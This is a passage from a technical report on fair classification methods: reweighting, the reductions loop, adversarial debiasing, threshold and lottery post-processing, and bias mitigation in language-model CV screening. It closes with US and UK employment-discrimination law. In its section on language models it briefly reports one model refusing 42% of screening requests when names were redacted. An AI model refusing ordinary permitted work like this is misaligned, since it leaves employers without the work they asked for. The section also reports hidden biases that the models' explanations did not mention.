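Suppose the groups are equal in size and m is 0.1. In a pool of N people, one wrong decision adds 1/N to the error rate. Selecting one more person from group A adds 2/N to that group's selection rate, because the group has N/2 members. Each selection from A therefore adds a penalty equal to 2m, or 0.2, of a wrong decision, and each selection from B subtracts the same amount.

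Suppose an applicant is qualified with probability p. Rejecting them is a mistake with probability p, and selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so without the fairness penalty, selection is better when p is above 0.5. The penalty adds 0.2 to the expected loss of selecting someone from group A. That loss becomes 1 − p + 0.2, which is less than p only when p is above 0.6. For group B, the penalty subtracts 0.2, so the loss is 1 − p − 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4.

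If the model doesn't have group membership as an input, it can only apply the charge on average, according to how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. The threshold becomes

0.5 + 0.1 × [P(A given features) − P(B given features)]

An applicant whose features make them 90% likely to be in group A faces a threshold of 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.58. One who is 10% likely to be in A faces 0.42, and one who is equally likely to be in either group faces 0.5. A member of group B who resembles members of group A therefore faces a higher threshold too. This report later discusses whether the law lets an employer use proxies in this way.

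Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that thresholds of this form minimise the combined cost. They also suggested training one model to estimate who is qualified and another to estimate who belongs to group A, then combining the two estimates with the formula. The developer can then change the multiplier without retraining either model.

Under equal opportunity, only selections of qualified people affect the disparity, so the penalty grows with p. In the hiring example, with 500 qualified people in group A and 300 in group B, a multiplier of 0.05 gives thresholds of about 0.56 for group A and 0.43 for group B.

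### The reductions approach

The formula doesn't tell the developer which multiplier to use. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find it through a game. A learner chooses models to keep the total cost low, and an opposing player raises the multipliers on any limit that the models break. For demographic parity, the limits compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate, and each group has one multiplier for exceeding it and another for falling short. The loop runs as follows:

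1. Give all the multipliers the same value. The charges for being too high and too low cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary, unconstrained one.
2. Use the current multipliers to calculate what selecting and rejecting each person in the training data would cost.
3. Train a model to minimise the total cost.
4. Measure how far the model breaks each limit, and add a multiple of that amount to a running total θ for the limit. The new multiplier for limit k is B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where B caps the sum of all the multipliers.
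5. Average all the models so far, and all the multipliers so far. Stop if neither player could improve its result by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 needs no special software. An ordinary training procedure that accepts weights will do, because the developer can label each record with its cheaper decision and weight it by the difference between the two costs. With the charge of 0.2 from the last example, the weights are:

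| Training record | Cost of rejecting | Cost of selecting | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 1 | 0.2 | Select | 0.8 |
| Unqualified, group A | 0 | 1.2 | Reject | 1.2 |
| Qualified, group B | 1 | −0.2 | Select | 1.2 |
| Unqualified, group B | 0 | 0.8 | Reject | 0.8 |

These are close to the weights that reweighing gave the same four sets of people (0.8, 1.2, 1.33 and 0.86). But reweighing sets its weights once, from the labels, while the loop keeps adjusting its weights in response to the model's decisions, so the loop would detect the gap that reweighing left in the skills-test example.

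Theory supports this use of weights. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that training with suitable error weights for each group yields the most accurate rule possible under a limit on disparity. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes at once, with error weights that vary from person to person.

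The averaging in step 5 matters because there may be no single model that meets the limit. In the hiring example, a multiplier below 0.3 has no effect, and the learner still selects 50% of group A and 28% of group B. Just above 0.3, the threshold for group A passes 0.8, and the learner rejects everyone in that group. The gap changes from 22 points in A's favour to 28 points in B's. The multiplier then falls, and the learner switches back to the first model. If the steps are small, the learner chooses the first model in about 56% of rounds and the second in 44%, so the average gap is 0.56 × 22 − 0.44 × 28, or zero.

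The result is therefore a randomised classifier, which picks one of the models at random for each applicant. Someone in group A with a score of 0.8 has a 56% chance of selection. An employer might struggle to explain this to the people it rejects. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search, in which the developer trains one model for each of a range of multipliers and picks the best. This is easy with two groups, but four groups require searching three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Even with only ten values per dimension, the developer would have to train a thousand models for demographic parity or a million for equalized odds.

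The approach covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not equal precision or calibration. Equal precision depends only on the people a model selects, and that group changes with every new model, so the costs in step 2 cannot express it.

In tests on four datasets, the loop matched or beat reweighing and relabelling. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting decisions after training, the subject of the next section, removed almost all of it but sometimes caused more errors. Most of the methods could cut the disparity sharply with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on a Dutch census dataset, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation.

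### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, measure disparity with a second model, an adversary that learns to predict a person's group from the output of the first model, the predictor. If a capable adversary does no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about the group. The adversary's loss is smooth, so the predictor can learn from it by the usual method.

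The adversary's inputs determine which fairness criterion the training enforces. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps it predict the group only if the score contains information about the group that the label doesn't. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on qualified people.

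At each step, the adversary adjusts its own weights to predict the group better. The predictor then changes its weights W in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ gives the direction in W that increases a loss fastest. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that lies along ∇L_A, and the third makes the adversary's task harder, with strength α.

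Suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (2, 1), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the middle term, the expression is (1, 1), so the predictor would lower its first weight, which would reduce the adversary's loss. Subtracting the middle term, (2, 0), leaves (−1, 1). The predictor now raises the first weight, which increases the adversary's loss, and lowers the second, which reduces its own loss.

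In a small simulation, the predictor received two inputs: the person's group r, either 0 or 1, and a measurement u that averaged one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. With the adversary, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r. The model used r to subtract the average difference between the groups from u, which it could not have done if the researchers had deleted r from the data.

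Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with an equalized odds constraint to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000. The constraint reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates between men and women were small enough to be due to chance.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
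| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The counts behind these rates are less encouraging. Among actual high earners, the new model correctly identified two more women and 222 fewer men. If lenders had used these predictions to decide who got a loan, qualified women would have been hardly better off.

### Setting the limit and reading the curve

A developer can limit the disparity with a hard constraint, which the model must meet, or discourage it with a penalty, which training balances against accuracy. For many smooth problems the two are equivalent, since every limit corresponds to some penalty weight. But the developer doesn't know that weight in advance and must train many models to find it. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) favors hard constraints for this reason, and also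 reports that raising a penalty far enough to shrink the disparity could reduce accuracy much more than imposing the limit directly.

In the hiring example, which is an extreme case, a penalty on the size of the gap has no effect when its weight is below 0.3 and closes the gap completely when its weight is above 0.3. No weight reliably produces a gap of 10 points, but a hard limit does. The table gives the most accurate result under each of several constraints, using the scores assumed earlier, with ties broken by lot.

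| Constraint | Group A selected | Group B selected | Errors among 2,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% | 360 | 82.0% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 38% | 28% | 432 | 78.4% |
| Equal selection rates | 28% | 28% | 492 | 75.4% |
| Equal selection rates, with all 780 places filled | 39% | 39% | 509 | 74.6% |
| Equal selection rates, and nobody already selected loses a place | 50% | 50% | 525 | 73.8% |

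The second and third rows show the same pattern as the bank example. Rejecting someone from group A with a score of 0.8 adds 0.6 errors on average, while selecting someone from group B with a score of 0.125 adds 0.75, so equality is reached with the fewest added errors by rejecting people. Equal opportunity has the same weakness, since the 63 rejections described earlier would add 38 errors, while the 240 extra selections would add 180. A developer who wants the constraint to help group B has to write that requirement into the problem, as in the last two rows.

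The first three rows are points on an accuracy-disparity curve, which plots the lowest achievable error against the size of the gap. To draw one, a developer trains models under a range of limits, measures each on data not used in training, and discards any model that has both higher error and a larger gap than another. The slope shows how much error each point of gap removed adds. Here it is 0.3 points, which is also the multiplier at which the learner switched models. Menon and Williamson proved that the ideal curve is convex when the developer measures disparity as a difference, so each further point removed adds at least as much error as the one before. The proof does not cover ratios such as the four-fifths rule.

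How steep the curve is depends on the features. A constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the features that identify qualified applicants reveal little about group membership, but a lot if they reveal both. A flat stretch is the easiest place to settle, since the developer can reduce the gap there with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond it, somebody has to decide how many extra errors a smaller gap is worth. If the labels are biased, some of the errors counted on the curve are actually correct decisions.

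A legal or policy standard can set the limit. To reach a ratio of 0.8 in the hiring example, the employer could cut group A's selection rate to 35% or raise group B's to 40%. Both changes add 90 errors, but few of the people affected would consider them equivalent. The first turns away 120 qualified people, while the second hires 15 more qualified people and 105 more unqualified ones.

Developers should also check how their software defines a limit. Agarwal and colleagues released their method in Fairlearn, a free Python library that now offers the loop, grid search and an adversarial method. AI Fairness 360, another free library, has a version of grid search that works with any yes-or-no classifier and can also equalise false positive rates. According to *BiMi Sheets*, the real gap between two groups can be twice the limit the developer enters. This is because the limit applies to the difference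 between each group and the overall average. In the hiring example, the overall selection rate is 39% and each group is 11 points away from it, so the present model would satisfy a limit of 0.11 despite its 22-point gap. That limit would have no effect, because *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves that the most accurate model remains the best choice if it already meets the limit.

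### When the constraint holds and the disparity remains

The covariance constraint limits the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the decision boundary, but equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose ten people in group A are all just above the boundary, at a distance of 0.1. In group B, nine are just below it, at −0.1, and one is far above it, at 1.9. Both groups average 0.1, so the covariance is zero, but the model selects everyone in group A and one person in ten from group B.

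Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the problem to people far from the boundary, who affect the average much more than they affect the selection rate. Because distance has no upper limit, a few such people can also make the result vary widely between samples. The researchers recommend a bounded substitute for the decision, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the boundary.

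A bounded curve helps only if it is steep enough. In the example, where the true gap is 90 percentage points, the standard sigmoid gives a gap of just 1, because nearly everyone is close to the boundary, where the curve is near 0.5. A curve ten times as steep gives 39, and one fifty times as steep gives 89. Khatti and colleagues use a different curve, a smoothed step, and combine it with hard constraints. If every person's value is within 0.05 of 0 or 1 and the smoothed gap is at most 2 points, the real gap cannot be much more than 7 points. With their optimisation method, steeper curves gave better results and did not make training harder, even though they are closer to the original staircase.

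A model can also meet the real limit in training but exceed it on new applicants. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most common kinds of model, the likely excess shrinks with the square root of the number of records in each group. If a model selects 39% of a group in training, chance alone could easily shift that rate by 3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 and by 14 in a group of 50. Meeting a 2-point limit in training is therefore weak evidence that the model will meet it on new applicants from the smaller group. Ferrara makes a similar point about groups defined by combinations such as race, sex and age, where an apparent violation may be noise. For equalized odds, the number of usable records is even smaller, because they must share a label as well as a group.

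A very flexible model can memorise its training records. It then has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in training even though the constraint has changed nothing. Its error rates on new people can still differ between groups. The developer can avoid being misled by using held-out records to choose the limit and the multiplier.

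Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right" because slightly wrong settings quickly make the weights diverge. In their census experiment, the first attempts often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, the criterion they had chosen. Gradually increasing α while reducing the predictor's step size helped. They proved that a model that converges against a strong enough adversary meets the criterion, but they admit that most neural networks violate the proof's assumptions. A weak adversary, like a simple proxy test, can also miss information about the group, so a developer should train a new, more flexible adversary on the finished model's output before trusting the result.

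### Constraining the effort needed to win approval

The same techniques can limit disparities that the standard criteria don't cover. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (July 2026), Fang, Chen and Ansell ask how much each rejected mortgage applicant would have to change to get approval. Suppose applicants can change only their income, and every extra $10,000 adds 0.4 to the weighted sum of features. An applicant at −0.8 then needs $20,000 more to reach the approval boundary at 0. When several features can change, effort is the smallest total change that reaches the boundary, with each feature's change weighted by how hard it is to make.

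They add a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the difference in average effort between rejected women and rejected men. This has a staircase of its own, because applicants join or leave the rejected group as the model changes. The researchers smooth it by counting each applicant as partly rejected, with a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(10 × (score − 0.5)))

An applicant who scores 0.3 counts for 0.88 of a person, and one who scores 0.6 counts for 0.27.

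The data covered 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Even when a model approved women and men at nearly equal rates, the women it rejected tended to be further from approval than the men it rejected, though the evidence is noisy. The largest gap between the two groups' distributions of effort averaged 12.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across five runs. The penalty cut the gap in average effort by more than half, with modest changes in predictive performance. A second version took account of how one change leads to others, as when higher income lowers an applicant's debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90% but predicted less well and raised the lender's expected losses.

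All the loans in the data had been granted, so the "rejected" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. Fang and his co-authors also suggest that the first version of the penalty may have led the model to reject more borderline applicants, which would lower the average effort without helping anyone. If three rejected women need efforts of 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and rejecting a fourth who needs only 0.4 lowers it to 1.6. A lender can check for this by comparing the effort that the same applicants need under the old and new models.

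## Adjusting decisions after training

An employer that buys its screening software usually can't retrain the model, but it can change how it uses the scores, which researchers call post-processing. To calculate the adjustment, the employer needs past cases with known outcomes. To apply it, the employer needs each applicant's score and group. Neither step requires the model's features or training software.

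### A threshold for each group

The simplest adjustment gives each group its own threshold, though US law restricts this in hiring, as the next section explains. If an employer lowers a group's threshold, it selects more qualified people and more unqualified ones, so the group's true positive rate and false positive rate both rise. A developer can plot the two rates for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. The resulting line, called an ROC curve, runs from the bottom left, where the employer selects nobody, to the top right, where it selects everybody. The better the scores separate qualified from unqualified people, the closer the curve comes to the top left.

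For equal opportunity, the developer chooses a height on the graph and finds the threshold at which each group's curve reaches that height. Hardt and colleagues tried this and several alternatives on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default, which means a default costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning down a borrower who would have repaid.

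| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap but reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit more because the lender could no longer benefit from the scores being more accurate for White applicants. The lender had to classify every group as badly as the group whose defaults the scores predicted worst, which made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race.

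An adjustment based only on scores, groups and outcomes does not account for why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In one, the score adds a bonus or penalty for race to a person's financial record, and the adjustment removes it. In the other, the score is wealth, which determines who repays and differs by race, and the adjustment adds a bonus or penalty for race. Many people would say the first adjustment removes profiling and the second is affirmative action. The two cases can produce identical data, so a developer can tell them apart only by knowing what the features mean.

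### Equalized odds by lottery

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates, which puts them at the same point on the graph. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the groups' curves cross, and they may not cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomize some decisions. Suppose an employer flips a coin for each applicant to decide whether to use a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. Applicants above 0.6 are always accepted, those below 0.4 never are, and those in between have a 50% chance. The group's two rates are then halfway between the rates for the two thresholds. By weighting the coin differently, the employer can reach any point on the straight line between the thresholds' points on the graph.

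Randomizing some decisions can give each group any combination of true and false positive rates between its ROC curve and the diagonal, which represents a pure lottery. Choosing the same point for every group from the overlap of these areas satisfies equalized odds, and the best such point is on the overlap's upper left edge.

The method also works if a model only answers yes or no. A group's reachable area then has four corners: selecting nobody, selecting everybody, following the model, and doing the opposite of what it recommends. In the hiring example, following the model puts group A at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, and group B at 10% and 70%. Turning away some of A's selected applicants at random moves A down and to the left. Accepting some of B's rejected applicants at random moves B up and to the right. If r is the share of A's selected applicants whom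 the employer turns away and a is the share of B's rejected applicants whom it accepts, the groups meet when

0.8(1 − r) = 0.7 + 0.3a, and 0.2(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.9a

The solution is r = a = 1/11.

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 | 455 | 280 | 345 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 72.7% | 70% | 72.7% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 18.2% | 10% | 18.2% |
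| Precision | 80% | 80% | 75% | 63% |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 78.2%. The ratio of selection rates rises from 0.56 to 0.76 but stays below four-fifths because the groups' base rates differ. About 36 qualified people in group A lose their places. Group B gains 65 places, but only eight of them go to qualified people.

An earlier table included a row in which both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The employer can't reach those rates by adjusting this model's decisions. If it accepted rejected members of group B at random until their false positive rate was 20%, their true positive rate would reach only 73%. It would need a model that ranks group B's applicants better. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise developers to adjust decisions only after they have run out of ways to improve the features and data.

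### Whether chance is acceptable

In this example, an applicant from group A with a score of 0.8 can be rejected at random while an applicant from group B with a score of 0.125 is hired at random. The employer would struggle to explain this to the rejected applicant, as with the randomised classifiers described earlier. The objection is stronger in bail decisions, because a court would be jailing some people because of a random number.

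A lottery is easier to defend when the employer can't tell the applicants apart. If 50 applicants have the same score and there are 20 places, a lottery treats them equally, whereas a tie-break such as the date of application might favour one group. The individual fairness constraint described earlier also requires a form of lottery. But the equalized odds lottery can choose an applicant over someone with a much higher score, and neither argument justifies that.

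An employer can reduce the role of chance by accepting a small gap in error rates between groups. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give an example in which allowing a gap of 5 percentage points makes randomisation unnecessary. In the hiring example, the same tolerance halves the share of applicants decided by lottery, to 1 in 22 in each group, and leaves accuracy at 80.1%. Some chance remains because the model gives each group only two different scores. Equal opportunity needs no lottery if the scores are fine-grained.

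Randomised decisions are also hard to audit. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that the threshold tool in the Fairlearn library gave different results in otherwise identical runs because its prediction step uses a random seed separate from the model's. An employer that doesn't set this seed may be unable to reproduce a decision that an applicant challenges.

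### How adjustment compares with other methods

Hundreds of papers since 2016 have tried to improve on this simple method by changing the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt tested whether these newer methods had succeeded, using about 11,000 models and six datasets. Their main experiments used US census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and compared error rates across four racial groups. The newer methods included learned representations, the reductions loop and grid search.

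They thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to threshold adjustment in two ways. Researchers usually required it to equalise error rates exactly while allowing their own methods some slack. They also often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could perform better only because its scores were more accurate. The first problem may partly explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that adjustment sometimes caused more errors than their loop.

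To correct the second problem, Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing". For each model, including those trained under a fairness constraint, they chose the group thresholds that maximized accuracy, ignoring fairness, which showed how good the model's scores were. They then picked the most accurate model, adjusted its thresholds to meet a series of limits on disparity, and tested the results on new records. At every level of disparity, this adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The reductions loop took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

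Fairness methods can still be useful in training. On three of the five census datasets, one of them produced the model with the best scores, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped. They conclude that once a developer has the most accurate scores available, however obtained, group thresholds are enough to reach the best balance between accuracy and equal error rates. They tested only equalized odds and only data in tables, not text or images. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's smaller study, described earlier, also favoured adjustment after training. But adjustment requires the employer to know and use each applicant's group when making decisions, while several of the training methods do not.

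### When adjustment widens a gap

Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to eight tasks, including predicting reoffending, bar exam results, loan defaults and students' grades, with two or three models per task and 21 cases in total. Under a demographic parity constraint, the gap in selection rates shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points. It grew in three of the four cases where it had been below 5 points. In agricultural lending, where the groups were types of business, one model's gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

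Most of the failures at the high end came from how the study measured disparity. It used the gap between the highest and lowest rates of any group, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single person could determine the result. For one model, the gap appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records, the same model's gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187, and 13 of the 14 cases improved.

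The remaining failure was a random forest, a model that can fit its training records almost perfectly. Narla had set the thresholds on those records, where the scores looked far more reliable than they would for new people. On the student data, the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. It fell to 0.007 when the thresholds were set on held-out records. Holding out records is essential for a very flexible model, but it gave smaller improvements for the other types of model, perhaps because it left fewer records for training.

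The evidence that adjustment harms nearly equal models is weaker, as it comes from only four cases, all in lending. The tool also changed the models' goal, because it chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, whereas the original models used the default threshold. In the agricultural example, the share of businesses that the model predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% defaulted. A gap of 3.1 points at rates around 17% is proportionally smaller than a gap of 0.9 points at rates around 2%. The ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04. Narla acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the new goal. A developer can do so by first choosing the best single threshold for the new goal and then measuring the further effect of the constraint.

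### Several criteria and a fixed number of places

When base rates differ, a model can't meet every criterion exactly, so some researchers try to come close on several. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, search each group's reachable area for the most accurate pair of points that keeps every gap within a chosen limit. Equal precision is harder to handle because precision is a ratio of the rates, so they fix a target precision, which makes the problem simple, and repeat the search with other targets. They then randomly change some decisions to move each group to its chosen point, reversing as few as possible.

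They set a limit of 5 points on the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. On new records, the average gaps were at most 5 points, except for precision, where they were 7. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on census incomes. The lottery reversed 6% and 3% of decisions respectively, not counting those changed by moving the thresholds. The total share of changed decisions must be higher, since accuracy can't fall by 10 points unless at least 10% of decisions change.

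Most of that loss was unavoidable with the scores they had, because a version that could see the test answers did hardly better. The hiring example shows why. If both groups had the same error rates, their selection rates would differ by

0.2 × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

where 0.2 is the difference in base rates. Keeping this below 5 points would allow the true positive rate to exceed the false positive rate by at most 25 points, compared with 60 now. The employer would have to ignore much of what the model knows. A disparity outside the list can also grow. In the COMPAS data, the groups' gap in the share of negative predictions that were wrong rose from 3 to 15 points. Jiang and Dobriban suggest that future methods could confine the lottery to part of the population.

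Many organisations also have a fixed number of places. The equalized odds lottery selects 800 people, but an employer with exactly 780 jobs has to take every extra place for group B from group A. To equalise the true positive rates at 72%, it would select about 450 people from A and 330 from B. It would then hire about 577 qualified people instead of 610.

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) use a single threshold for everyone. They choose the threshold that gives the best weighted balance of missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates between groups. If it would select more people than the organisation can handle, they raise it until the number is within capacity. When the organisation could handle 25% of people, capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of the settings they tried. In those settings, giving more weight to equality had no effect,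 and large gaps remained. On census income data, their method found 70% of high earners, but the true positive rates of men and women differed by 25 percentage points.

Singh and colleagues report that demographic parity performed far worse, finding only 18% of high earners. Their version selected 17% of people, so it did little better than a random draw. An organisation could instead select the top-scoring quarter of each group, which would equalise selection rates and still use the scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much demographic parity has to reduce performance.

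### Instructions to language models

A language model that screens CVs may answer only "yes" or "no", leaving no score to adjust. With an open model, a developer can calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". The lottery works without a score, but it requires reliable records of outcomes as well as the model's answers. Telling the model not to discriminate takes much less work.

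Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 percentage points in simple tests to 11, in favour of Black candidates, when the prompt described a real company. Removing phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference in the commercial models they tested.

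The gaps were also hard to predict. Three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered directly, but no measurable gap when they had to explain their reasoning first. The gaps returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations would not have revealed them. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also found biases that models did not mention, across three tasks and six models, and every bias involving sex or race favoured women or minorities.

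Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that instructions are unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-format CVs from 1 to 10, with each CV shown under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the models were told to disregard name and gender, the difference was 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found two other prompt changes ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified but recommended lower pay for them, so an employer that checked only who got an interview would miss the difference in pay.

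*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had somewhat better results with instructions, which partly reduced bias. But the instructions also moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they had no information about race or gender. Telling the models to ignore race and gender made them say "yes" more often. An instruction can therefore narrow the gap between groups while changing decisions for everyone.

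Removing the information is more dependable. When Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names automatically, the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was bound to happen because the CVs in each pair differed only in the name. Real CVs contain other clues, such as career breaks and women's colleges. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps on CVs without names when they added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. Removing names can also lead a model to refuse requests. GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests when a privacy marker replaced the name.

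### Changing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They collected activations for many short, artificial descriptions of people and averaged them separately for Black and White people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that carries information about race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation v with

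v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, b is 2, and a CV that measures 2.8 moves to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers applied the edit at every layer of the model and to every word or part of a word.

In four open models, the edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the directions came from text with more explicit signals. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates in the simple tests changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the measurement to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged one family of models. An employer that uses a model only through a supplier's website can't make the edit itself. The study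 covered just two races and two genders, and most of its tests didn't include a detailed job description.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that moving activations along a direction for expertise noticeably changed hiring rates, which is evidence that such directions influence decisions. It also found that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions a model makes internally, so a small gap in interview rates does not prove that the bias has gone. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) edited individual neurons in models that were guessing people's race or ethnicity. Changing neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated the most common error, but a less direct version of the edit left some of the bias.

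*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. A developer who neutralises race should therefore remeasure the gaps for sex, age and disability. Combining methods may help. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) weakened gender stereotypes inside models before adapting them to a task, and got its most consistent improvements when it also corrected for bias in the task.

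## Reducing disparity when groups may not be treated differently

Group thresholds, lotteries and repaired features all require an employer to know each applicant's group and act on it. US law forbids much of this in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. There is little case law on whether a model's score counts as such a test, but the score serves the same purpose. An employer whose model selects 50% of group A and 28% of group B therefore risks a lawsuit whether it keeps the model or closes the gap by setting a different cut-off for each group.

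UK employers have slightly more freedom to treat groups differently. The Equality Act 2010 lets them prefer a member of an under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate, but not as a general policy, so a permanently lower threshold would almost certainly be unlawful.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed (58%), along with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ten candidates who scored high enough to be eligible for the eight vacancies were all White. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued.

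The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters in 2009. The city had discarded the results because of the successful candidates' race, which was disparate treatment unless the city had "a strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Black pass rate was 0.54 of the White rate, but the Court held that a ratio below four-fifths was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

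The Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In the hiring example, the employer can compare several models on past records and choose one before anyone applies. If it scored the 2,000 applicants and then cancelled the results because group B's ratio was 0.56, that would look much like what New Haven did, but it could still replace the model for the next round. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* summarises Pauline Kim's argument that the Court's reasoning does not apply to an employer that changes its hiring practices for the future. Kim stresses that the firefighters had already spent time and money preparing for the exam.

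### Group data in training but not in decisions

Several of the training methods described earlier use group labels to set a model's weights, but the resulting formula doesn't include the group. Two applicants with the same features get the same score, whatever their race or sex. This is the main argument that such a model is lawful, because disparate treatment is chiefly about individual decisions that rest on a protected attribute, not overall policies that take a group's interests into account. The 1991 ban on altering test results is also harder to apply, because a newly trained model has no earlier result to alter.

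*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* also distinguishes quotas, which are unlawful, from policies that value diversity but let the final numbers vary. A penalty on disparity resembles the second kind of policy more than a constraint that forces equal rates does. The chapter warns that neither this distinction nor the one between training and decisions would settle a case. It also describes an exception for affirmative action. The Supreme Court has allowed employers to favour a group to correct a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job, provided they do not unnecessarily harm other candidates. The legal scholar Jason Bent has argued that this exception should cover algorithms.

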